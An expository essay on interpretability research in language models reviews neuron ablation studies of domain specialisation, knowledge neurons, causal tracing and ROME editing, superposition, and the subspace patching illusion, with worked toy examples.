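*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest search for dissociations so far. It tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. These domains correspond to separate networks in the human brain. The models' average accuracy ranged from 81% to 85% across the domains.

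Each task consisted of pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". Han and colleagues used attribution patching to estimate how much each feed-forward neuron contributed to the difference at the last token before the answer. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons that most supported the right answer (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model).

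The overlap of two sets is the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If the two sets are equally large, this means they share about 23% and 6% of their neurons, respectively. So even two tasks in the same domain have mostly different top neurons. But tasks in different domains still share far more neurons than random sets of this size, which would have an overlap of only about 0.05%.

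A clustering procedure that didn't use the domain labels grouped the tasks into nearly the same four domains. The agreement was 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Han and colleagues then ablated the neurons they had selected for one task while the model did another. They replaced each activation with its value on the alternative version of the second task's prompt. For example, they might select neurons on a multiplication task, then run the model on "132 − 129 =" with those neurons set to their values for "130 − 129 =". Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when both tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they weren't.

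The results varied between domains (losses are in percentage points):

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on own domain from own neurons | Loss on other domains from own neurons | Loss on own domain from other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
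| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language shows the clearest double dissociation from the other domains. Task difficulty can't explain it, since ablating each set of neurons most impairs the tasks associated with that set. For social reasoning, the ablation results were not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.074 and 0.146).

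The 25.9-point average depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 380 (20 × 19) of the 580 pairs of different tasks within a domain. Weighting each domain equally gives about 19 points.

### Separate examples and similar tasks

If a researcher selects neurons and measures their effect on the same examples, chance features of those examples can exaggerate the effect. Han and colleagues largely avoided this by always testing the neurons on a different task from the one used to select them. But they don't describe splitting the examples within a task, so it isn't clear how much a task's set of neurons would change with new examples.

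Some tasks within a domain are also very similar. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these". One code task includes conditionals and loops, and two others test conditionals and loops separately. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. Average losses within a domain therefore partly reflect how well neurons transfer between near-duplicates. The overlap doesn't make the dissociation spurious, but a fairer test would select neurons on some of a domain's tasks and ablate them on others with a different format.

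The separation is clearest among the neurons with the highest scores and much weaker in larger sets. The overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across them for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%. Ablating 5% of the neurons in Qwen2.5-32B lowered performance by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across them.

### Three ways of ablating

For Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with means and zeros as replacements. Each cell gives the loss on a domain's own tasks, then the loss on other domains:

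| Domain | Alternative prompt | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three methods show the dissociation, but replacing the neurons' activations with means or zeros causes much smaller losses than replacing them with activations from the alternative prompt. As Han and colleagues note, activations from the alternative prompt push the model towards the wrong answer. The large losses therefore show that the neurons carry information about the answer, but they exaggerate how much the model depends on those neurons. The model loses only 1.8 points on physical reasoning when the neurons are held at their means.

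Patching from the alternative prompt also misses neurons whose activations are the same on both prompts. For example, a plural-subject detector's neurons probably have the same activations on two subtraction prompts. Zeroing doesn't have this limitation, and zeroing the language neurons still lowered performance in the other domains by only 0.7 points. The zero-ablation results are therefore more useful for assessing the claim about separate domains than their small size suggests.

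These results conflict with those of AlKhamissi and colleagues. Ablating "language" units left AlKhamissi and colleagues' models unable to do anything but barely affected reasoning in the other group's models, most likely because the two groups selected different things. AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted sentences with non-words, which selects units that help a model process any meaningful text. The other group contrasted phrases such as "The key is" and "The keys are", which selects units that track singular and plural. AlKhamissi and colleagues also ablated ten times as large a share of their units, which were entries of the residual stream, and each entry receives contributions from many neurons. The two studies' measurements are compatible, but at most one of the studies can have identified the models' language system.

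### GPT-2 and the meaning of words

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, so neurons for those words could create the appearance of separate domains. To check whether the data alone produce the pattern, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. It answered both versions of a prompt correctly 77% of the time for language, but only 3% to 9% of the time in the reasoning domains. (Guessing would give 25%; GPT-2 did worse because it usually preferred the same answer to both versions.)

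The overlap within domains was still 2.67 times the overlap across them, mostly because of the language tasks. Without those tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was only borderline significant. Han and colleagues call the effect in GPT-2 an order of magnitude weaker than in the large models, but their measured effect size for GPT-2 was 0.37, about half the smallest for a large model (0.68).

This is good evidence that the prompts don't produce the pattern in every network. But it doesn't isolate reasoning, because GPT-2 hardly distinguished the two versions of a reasoning prompt, so attribution patching had little to find. A large model that understood the prompts but reasoned badly would be a better comparison.

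A further control used the words themselves. Han and colleagues computed how similar the tasks' prompts were in four ways and tried to recover the domains from each:

| Measure of similarity | Agreement with the four domains | Extra overlap for tasks in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Average word meaning (GloVe) | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Sentence meaning (SBERT) | 0.39 | 0.14 |
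| Qwen2.5-32B's input vectors | 0.04 | 0.42 |

None came close to the 0.78 obtained from the neurons. The last column shows how much more two tasks overlap, in standard deviations, if they share a domain, after accounting for the similarity of their prompts. The difference remained significant in every case, but it was much smaller after accounting for sentence meaning, so meaning probably explains part of the pattern. The control also covers only the prompts, and two tasks could share neurons because they call for similar answers, such as numbers. Similar answers can't be the whole explanation, since arithmetic problems in digits and in words also recruited many of the same neurons.

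### Overlap and interchangeable circuits

Hanna and colleagues had found less orderly results in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared formal language tasks, such as subject-verb agreement and forming the plural of an invented word, with functional ones, such as naming a capital city or tracking which object is in which box. For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks that can do the task while the rest of the model takes its activations from a different prompt. They required each circuit to preserve at least 85% of the model's performance.

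If the formal tasks share a language network, their circuits should overlap much more with one another than with the circuits for functional tasks. The median overlap was only slightly higher between formal tasks (0.15) than between formal and functional tasks (0.11). Between functional tasks, it was also 0.11.

But circuits did other tasks of their own type, formal or functional, better than tasks of the other type. Two circuits can share few neurons and still perform alike, because a network may have several ways to do the same thing. In the alarm network, A and T are enough to detect smoke if the other neurons keep their values from clean air, and so are B and T. These two circuits do the same job but share only one neuron out of three, an overlap of 1/3. The circuit for gas, C and T, has the same overlap with each of them but can't detect smoke. Running one task's circuit on another task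 reveals this difference, which the overlap doesn't show.

In the version they published in 2026, Hanna and colleagues conclude that formal tasks probably share a set of mechanisms, though not every formal task needs all of them. This conclusion is closer to Han and colleagues' result than the overlaps alone would lead one to expect. The two studies also differ in method. Hanna and colleagues treat an entire feed-forward block as one component, so they can't tell whether two tasks use different neurons inside it. Their "functional" group mixes facts, arithmetic and object tracking, which Han and colleagues would expect to differ from one another. They also looked for circuits sufficient for a task, whereas ablating a few neurons can ruin a task without revealing everything it needs.

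### Grammar and social reasoning

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied language at a finer scale. For each of 67 grammatical patterns in seven models, they used a localizer to find the 1% of residual stream entries, or units, that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They selected units on half of the sentence pairs and ablated them on the other half, a check that Han and colleagues don't describe. Ablation lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average loss ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma.

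The units selected using each half of the data overlapped by 63% to 95%. But no unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 patterns, which counts against a general grammar module. The exception was agreement, as in "the keys are" or "these boys", where different types shared 15–23% of their units with one another and only 6–8% with other kinds of grammar.

Five of the eight tasks in Han and colleagues' language domain test grammatical agreement, and a sixth, forming plurals of invented words, depends partly on it. Their clear result for language may therefore be largely about agreement.

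It is also unclear how specific the agreement units are to grammar. As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others that changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded to these swaps had a 13.3% overlap with the agreement units. The researchers interpret this as support for a grammatical role, since it is lower than the overlap between types of agreement. But it is higher than the agreement units' overlap with other kinds of grammar, so some agreement units may respond to odd sentences in general. Ablating the agreement units and testing the model on unrelated tasks would help show whether they do.

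A different control in the same study suggests that the localizer does not tend to pick outliers. Kryvosheieva and colleagues randomly labeled grammatical sentences as "grammatical" or "ungrammatical" and ran the localizer twice on separate data. If it tended to pick outliers, it should have picked the same units both times, but the two sets shared only about 1% of their units, as random sets would.

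For social reasoning, *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) improved on the earlier localizer by using 1,400 stories and more closely matched controls. In one story, Nora means to share 20 euros equally with Ben, but a glitch changes her offer to 1 euro and he rejects it. Half of the prompts contain a question about what Ben believes, and the other half contain a question about how much money he has. Because the story is the same in both, its events and characters can't explain a difference in a unit's activation.

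They zeroed up to 1% of units in 20 models and compared the result with zeroing the same number of unselective units. The selected units mattered more than the unselective ones for tasks about mental states and for pragmatics (understanding what a speaker implies), but the difference was small. On the scale of their statistical model, the effect on mental-state tasks was 0.25 relative to the intact model and only 0.06 relative to zeroing unselective units.

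Ablating the selected units also had no clear effect on general language tests. This doesn't establish a dissociation, because the difference between the effects on pragmatics and on general language was uncertain, with a credible interval from −0.07 to 0.41. A clear effect on one task and an unclear effect on another don't show that the effects differ. Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that the ablations did similar harm to tracking objects through a story, which requires no reasoning about minds.

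This fits Han and colleagues' weak result for social reasoning and AlKhamissi and colleagues' mixed one. It may mean that social reasoning relies on more general abilities, or that the tasks labelled "social reasoning" have little in common.

### Neurons that fit no category

Findings from biology suggest caution about applying such labels to most neurons. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* reports on an analysis of recordings from 43 regions of the mouse cortex, made while the animals turned a wheel to centre an image. Lorenzo Posani and colleagues looked for groups of neurons with similar responses. They found no distinct groups within a region, except in the primary sensory areas. Elsewhere, clear groups appeared only when they compared regions. Stefano Fusi, who helped lead the work, warns against reducing neurons to the labels researchers give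 them.

The mouse study doesn't contradict Han and colleagues, who selected one neuron in a thousand for each task and didn't claim that the rest fall into categories. It also recorded responses during a single task, and didn't test what the animals could do without particular neurons. The study does weaken the analogy between model neurons and the brain, because the human brain networks that Han and colleagues use as a guide consist of whole regions, which can be specialised even when most of their neurons aren't.

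The mouse researchers also note that earlier studies, which typically lowered one electrode into the brain, could overlook quiet neurons that respond to many things. Selecting only the top 0.1% of neurons carries a similar risk.

### From mattering for a task to performing a function

If a later study repeated the double dissociation with new tasks and every kind of ablation gave the same result, it would be reasonable to say that the neurons specialise by subject matter, meaning that they contribute more to some domains than to others. It would still not follow that they *do* arithmetic or grammar.

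Removing any neuron on a path causes the same errors, so a double dissociation, like a single ablation, can't distinguish between neurons on the same path. Suppose one neuron detects smoke and activates a second, which starts a sprinkler, while a third detects gas and activates a fourth, which closes a valve. A double dissociation separates the first pair from the second, but it doesn't show which neuron in the first pair detects smoke and which starts the sprinkler.

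The paired prompts that Han and colleagues used make this ambiguity worse. One physical task asks whether ice cream or a clothes hamper should go at the top of a backpack, and the alternative prompt asks which should go at the bottom. Ice cream is equally fragile in both, so a neuron that represents its fragility may get a score of zero. The neurons that score highly could track the word "top" or the answer "ice cream". Three of the logic tasks have a similar problem, since their alternative prompts change "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?" The seven physical tasks with worked examples don't have this problem because their alternative prompts change the physical situation.

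Han and colleagues also scored neurons only at the last token before the answer, which probably favours neurons with a response role. Most of the neurons they found were in the middle to late layers, while the language set also included many in the early layers. They suggest that early neurons parse the text for later reasoning, which is plausible, but a neuron's depth alone doesn't establish either role.

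A researcher could test the neurons' roles by changing the words the model answers with. If the original task is to say whether an object "floats" or "sinks", she could give the model worked examples that use "red" for floating and "blue" for sinking, then patch the selected neurons' activations from a prompt about a rubber duck into one about an iron chain. Neurons that recognise floating should move the answer from "blue" to "red", while neurons that only promote the word "floats" should not. To claim that some neurons link recognition to word promotion, she would also have to use path patching to trace the connections into and out of them.

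## What counts as the location of a function

The reasoning neurons that Han and colleagues selected lay mostly in the middle to late layers, so it is tempting to say that the models reason there. But a claim about where a function is can mean four different things:

- **Presence:** someone can read the relevant information from the activations at that place.
- **Storage:** the weights at that place contain something the network learned and needs for the function.
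- **Use:** later parts of the network rely on the activations at that place in ordinary runs.
- **Control:** a researcher can alter the behaviour by changing something at that place.

The four senses give different answers even for the alarm network's response to smoke:

| Sense | Location |
|---|---|
| Presence | A, B and D, and partly T |
| Storage | the weights from smoke to A and B, and from A and B to T |
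| Use | A and B as a pair, and T |
| Control | A, B, C and T |

C is on the last list although it carries no information about smoke in the original network. To make the network ignore smoke, a researcher could give C a new weight of −2 on the smoke input. If C can take negative values, A + B + C is then s + s + g − 2s = g, so on all four inputs the alarm sounds only if there is gas.

Most research on location has studied facts in language models. For example, the prompt "The Space Needle is in" doesn't contain the word "Seattle", so the model has to supply it from its weights, and researchers try to find out which ones.

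### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that express particular facts in BERT. They wrote each fact as a triple, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and had BERT fill in the last item in sentences like "The capital of Ireland is __". For each fact, they searched the model's 36,864 feed-forward neurons as follows:

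1. Score every neuron on each of several sentences that express the fact.
2. For each sentence, keep the neurons that score at least 20% as high as the best one.
3. Keep only neurons that pass for at least 70% of the sentences. Different wordings should share the neurons for the fact, but not those for grammar or particular words.
4. Raise or lower the 70% in steps of 5 points until the facts of each relation have an average of two to five neurons.

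If a is the neuron's activation and P(z) is the probability of the right answer with the activation set to z, the score is

attribution = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" scores a neuron by integrating the gradient of the correct answer's probability, P, as the neuron's activation rises from 0 to its normal value, a. The paper approximates this integral by adding up the gradient at 20 steps. The exact integral equals P(a) − P(0), which is how much the probability falls when the neuron is set to zero. For example, if the probability of "Dublin" is 0.6 normally and 0.5 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.1.

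This search found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. That average is not evidence that facts occupy few neurons, because the last step of the search keeps the number within a range set in advance. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09.

Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons that simply had high activations had almost no effect. The zeroing result is partly circular, since the score already measures what zeroing does. The doubling result is better evidence, and so is a test on text from the web. In that test, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 on sentences that had contained both terms of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin,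 and 0.019 on sentences chosen only for containing the first term.

These results support a claim about use. They are weaker evidence about storage, because Dai and colleagues examined neurons only at the position of the missing word, where BERT produces its answer. A neuron there could promote "Dublin" because an earlier layer had retrieved it. Most of the neurons they identified were in the top layers, as one would expect if they had a response role.

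Dai's group also edited facts. They subtracted the embedding of the old answer from each selected neuron's writing vector and added eight times the embedding of a new one. The new answer became BERT's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. This shows that editing the selected neurons can control the answer, but a neuron that fires on the prompt and writes a large multiple of the embedding of "Rome" will promote "Rome" whatever it wrote before.

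### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced facts through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using three runs:

1. **Clean run:** give the model "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its activations.
2. **Corrupted run:** add random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
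3. **Restored run:** repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite the state at one token and one layer with its value from the clean run.

This is a restoring patch in which the receiver is a noisy copy of the donor. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, or nearly half. At that token, restoring the output of feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there.

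Restoring a state at the last token of "Space Needle" could restore the answer only because the state identifies the building for later layers. Meng and colleagues tested this by restoring states while freezing the feed-forward blocks at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention did not cause this change. The middle feed-forward blocks therefore seem to add something to the state that is needed to produce the answer. This evidence about what the blocks add supports a claim of storage much better than the tracing results alone.

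Meng's group proposed that the middle blocks take in a subject and output properties the model has memorised about it, and that attention then copies those properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle blocks could store any fact equally well.

### Editing a fact in the weights

To test the proposal, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the writing weights of one feed-forward block. It treats those weights as a memory W that turns a key k, the activations of the block's neurons, into a value v, the block's output, so that Wk = v. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

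1. Find the key by averaging the neurons' activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over 50 short random introductions.
2. Search for a value that makes the model answer "Paris" but hardly changes how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Replace W with a matrix that turns the key into the new value:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ  where  Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and helps the edit disturb other memories as little as possible. Suppose C and W both leave every vector unchanged, the key is (1, 0) and the new value is (0, 2). Λ is then (−1, 2), and the new matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 2). It leaves (0, 1) unchanged because that key is perpendicular to the edited one, but it turns (1, 1), which overlaps with the edited key, into (0, 3) instead of (1, 1).

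Meng's group tested ROME on 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the purpose. After all or nearly all edits, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and this held for 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. With the knowledge-neuron method, the false answer was more probable for only 28.7% of the facts, compared with 22.2% before editing.

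ROME's edits generalised best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, where the effects measured by tracing were largest. Meng's group took this agreement as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

### Whether tracing predicts the best layer to edit

That agreement holds for averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether it holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, could complete correctly. Many had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method usually edit. The group then edited each fact at several layers and measured

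rewrite score = (new P(false answer) − old P(false answer)) / (1 − old P(false answer))

An edit that raises the false answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. If tracing reveals the right place to edit, edits at a layer should score higher for facts with a large tracing effect there. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

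ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. This left little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% may just reflect failures at the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues found similar results with other models, measures of success and editing methods, including ones whose success depended less on the layer.

They also tried to make editing more like tracing. They erased facts, strengthened them, and trained the model to give the right answer even with noise added to the subject, which is almost exactly what tracing tests. Tracing results predicted editing success best in this last case, but they still explained only about 3% more of the variation in success than the choice of layer alone.

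Their explanation is that a transformer builds up information over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The edit to C in the alarm network works similarly. They conclude that tracing shows where the model's activations carry the information, but not where a change to the weights would be most effective.

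This seems right, and distinguishing the four senses shows that the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Tracing measures presence and use, and editing measures control, but neither measures storage directly. The freezing experiment comes closer, but it gives an average over facts and can't show which layer stores a particular fact.

Later work on editing can be read the same way. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) edited better overall when it located the neurons for only 200 facts, about a quarter of its dataset, than when it used all of them. The paper takes this as a sign that related facts lie close together, but it could equally mean that the exact location doesn't matter much. The neuron-level method in *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) doesn't edit the last layers because changes there may damage the model's language, which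 is a good reason to edit elsewhere but doesn't show where the facts are.

*Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025) concludes from activation patching that factual recall is localised while associative reasoning is spread over intermediate representations, and recommends choosing edits on that basis. The conclusion is about which representations the network uses, and Hase's results suggest that the recommendation about edits needs a separate test.

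### Whether the neurons hold knowledge

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar. They looked for the neurons behind BERT's choice between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those", and found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. The plural neuron, number 1094 in layer 9, met the search criteria for every tested pair of a plural determiner and a noun. The singular neuron met them for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of pairs with "that".

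Zeroing the plural neuron also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had not used those words. But it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that occurs more often with plurals but can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar. On the main tests of agreement, zeroing such neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices.

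They also tested whether ROME's edits have the consequences that a change of knowledge should have. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After an edit that taught it to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. An edit that changed "the authors … are" to "the authors … is" did not change the verb it used with "the pilots". They conclude that feed-forward blocks store patterns of token expression rather than knowledge.

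These are good objections to calling the neurons' content knowledge, but weaker ones to the claim that the blocks store something specific. Meng's group had already acknowledged that ROME's associations run in one direction, so reversing one takes a second edit. One test is also unfair. The edited model continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", but the edit doesn't imply that Rome is no longer the capital of Italy. The toothache example is more serious, because an edit that depends on the exact word has changed the model's response to that word, not a belief about dentists.

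The grammar result doesn't count against location either, since facts and plurals may both be located in neurons if the same search finds neurons for each. But it is a reason not to use the search to show that facts are special. Niu's group found neurons for both in the same top layers, but the search selects neurons that change the answer just before the model gives it, so it may find such neurons for almost any task.

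Niu's group agrees with Hase's group about tracing but objects to the broader suggestion that understanding a model's mechanisms may not help people change it. Niu's group blames the narrow focus on feed-forward blocks and expects an account that includes attention to give better control. Neither study settles this, because neither group used a full account of a circuit to choose an edit.

### Edits that work in random places

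Changing a likely location in a model and getting the expected behaviour does not always confirm that the function is located there. Wang and Veitch (2025) give a counterexample in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions.

Earlier researchers trained probes to distinguish true answers from false ones, selected the 16 attention heads with the most accurate probes, and made the model more truthful by adding a vector to those heads' outputs. Wang and Veitch repeated this and compared the selected heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads. Intervening on the selected heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in them.

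But the vector came from the same activations as the probe. A head whose activations hardly distinguish true from false answers gives a poor vector, so it fails whether or not a better edit exists. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could for each set of heads. If o is the combined output of all heads in a layer and W is the matrix through which they write to the residual stream, the edit adds

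(a · o) W b

Training chooses the vectors a and b so that true answers become more likely and false ones less likely, and b is zero except at the chosen heads. The edit worked about as well at the 16 selected heads as training the heads' output weights throughout the model, but it often worked just as well at random heads. The researchers then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of them were each enough on their own. None of the 5 had an accurate probe. If the sample is typical, about 200 of the model's heads would each be enough on their own.

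However, the edits are less local than they seem. The restriction applies to b but not to a, so an edit that writes through one head can still read from all 32 heads in its layer. Some edits to random heads may therefore have worked by using information from neighbouring heads. This weakens the conclusion that many single heads are sufficient. The original inference still fails, because a successful edit doesn't identify the head that carried the information.

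Wang and Veitch conclude that successful editing gives little or no evidence of location. They tested only one behaviour in one model, but their conclusion agrees with Hase's result on facts, and the reason for it applies to trained edits in general. A trained edit contains information from its training data, so it shows what a location can be made to do. An edit is better evidence if the researcher specifies it in advance and shows that equally good edits fail elsewhere. The comparison with random heads under the simple vector was an attempt at this, but it failed because the edits were not equally good.

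The selected heads still had a small advantage when the task was to rank given answers rather than write new ones. They may carry information about truth without being the only place to control truthfulness.

### Neurons with several meanings

All of these claims also depend on the unit of analysis. A search for the neuron that stores a fact can't succeed if the network spreads the fact over many neurons and uses each of them for many facts. This happens in superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

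Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and has to represent smoke, gas and flood. It can give them three directions at equal angles:

smoke = (1, 0)  gas = (−0.5, 0.87)  flood = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction and setting negative results to 0:

| What is present | Activations | Smoke reading | Gas reading | Flood reading |
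|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gas | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flood | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Smoke and gas | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when only one feature is present, too weak when two are, and useless when all three are. If each feature is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together on only about 0.03% of inputs, so the network can represent a third feature with very little added error. If the features were common, the network would perform better if it represented only two.

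Suppose a researcher tests the second neuron on smoke and gas. Its activation is 0.87 for gas and 0 for smoke. Zeroing it cuts the gas reading from 1 to 0.25 and leaves the smoke reading at 1. She would reasonably conclude that it is the gas neuron. But zeroing it also reduces the flood reading by the same amount, and she didn't test flood. With the neuron at zero, gas and flood both give (−0.5, 0), so the network can't distinguish them.

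The first neuron has an activation of −0.5 for both gas and flood, so that neuron alone can't show which of them is present. A claim that one neuron does one job is therefore false here, because each neuron helps represent several features, and identifying either gas or flood requires both neurons.

### Directions and sparse autoencoder features

The main argument for directions is that a researcher who uses them as units can describe this layer exactly, with one direction per feature. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out that people have known since the 1980s that single neurons often play several roles. They add that ordinary patching of neurons will miss representations spread over many of them.

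Directions overlap, so even the right one is hard to change by itself. Here, replacing the smoke component of a gas-only run with its value from a smoke run gives (1, 0.87). The smoke reading rises to 1, but the gas reading falls to 0.25, although the researcher meant to change only smoke. There are also infinitely many directions, so the researcher has to choose one, and a search through enough of them may find one that passes the test for the wrong reason.

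A sparse autoencoder reduces the choice to a finite list. In this example, it could learn the three feature directions, because each one lets it represent an input that has one feature with a single active element. Nobody has to name the features in advance.

But the list depends on the autoencoder as well as the network. Smoke and gas together give (0.5, 0.87), a vector of length 1. An autoencoder can represent this with the smoke and gas elements, each at strength 1, or it can add a fourth element for the combination and use that alone. A common penalty on the total strength of the active elements favours the fourth element, if the autoencoder has room for it and the combination is frequent enough. The network's next layer still reads only smoke, gas and flood. So finding a feature with an autoencoder doesn't show that the network uses it as a unit.

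| Unit | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | The network itself fixes the list, and the non-linearity acts on each one separately. | It may have several meanings, or only part of one. |
| Direction | It can match a feature that the network spreads over many neurons. | There are infinitely many, and patching one can disturb others. |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | It comes from a finite list that no one has to label in advance. | The list varies with the autoencoder, which may rewrite the activations imperfectly. |

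The neuron is still a reasonable unit where the evidence supports it. BERT's plural neuron passed the search for every plural pair and affected plural words outside the search, which would be surprising if number were spread evenly over thousands of neurons. The weights also matter, because the next layer in the example can separate gas from flood only by reading both neurons. If training forced most weights to zero, so that each later neuron could read only a few earlier ones, the network would be more likely to keep a feature in one neuron or a few. A claim about single neurons would then be easier to defend, but the evidence would apply only to networks trained that way.

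### The subspace illusion

Searching for directions creates a problem of its own, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call an interpretability illusion. To patch a direction v of length 1, a researcher replaces only the part of the activations that lies along it:

h′ = h_receiver + (v · h_donor − v · h_receiver) v

Patching along a direction v can change the output as if it had changed a feature, even though the network doesn't use v to represent that feature. This happens when v combines a part that varies with the feature but doesn't affect the output with a dormant part, which would affect the output if changed but doesn't vary on real inputs.

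The alarm network already has an unread neuron, D, which copies smoke. Suppose it also has a neuron E, which is 0 on every real input and which T reads with a weight of 2. The donor has smoke and the receiver has neither smoke nor gas, so (D, E) is (1, 0) in the donor and (0, 0) in the receiver. For the direction v = (0.71, 0.71), the donor's dot product is 0.71 and the receiver's is 0, which gives

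h′ = (0, 0) + 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0.5, 0.5)

T now receives 2 × 0.5 = 1 from E, and the alarm sounds. No other patch of these two neurons has any effect:

| What the researcher patches | (D, E) afterwards | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| D alone | (1, 0) | silent |
| E alone | (0, 0) | silent |
| Both D and E | (1, 0) | silent |
| The direction (0.71, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.5) | sounds |

The patch switches on E through the difference in D. Without the other three rows, the researcher would conclude that the direction carries the network's information about smoke.

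Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name task. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction by gradient descent so that patching it has the intended effect on the output. They looked for the direction that carries information to the name mover heads about whether the right name came first or second. They searched the neurons of layer 8, a layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and, separately, the residual stream after that layer. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the right name's average lead of about 3.5 logits. A 100% reduction removes the lead, and a larger one reverses it.

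| Patch | Reduction in the lead | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

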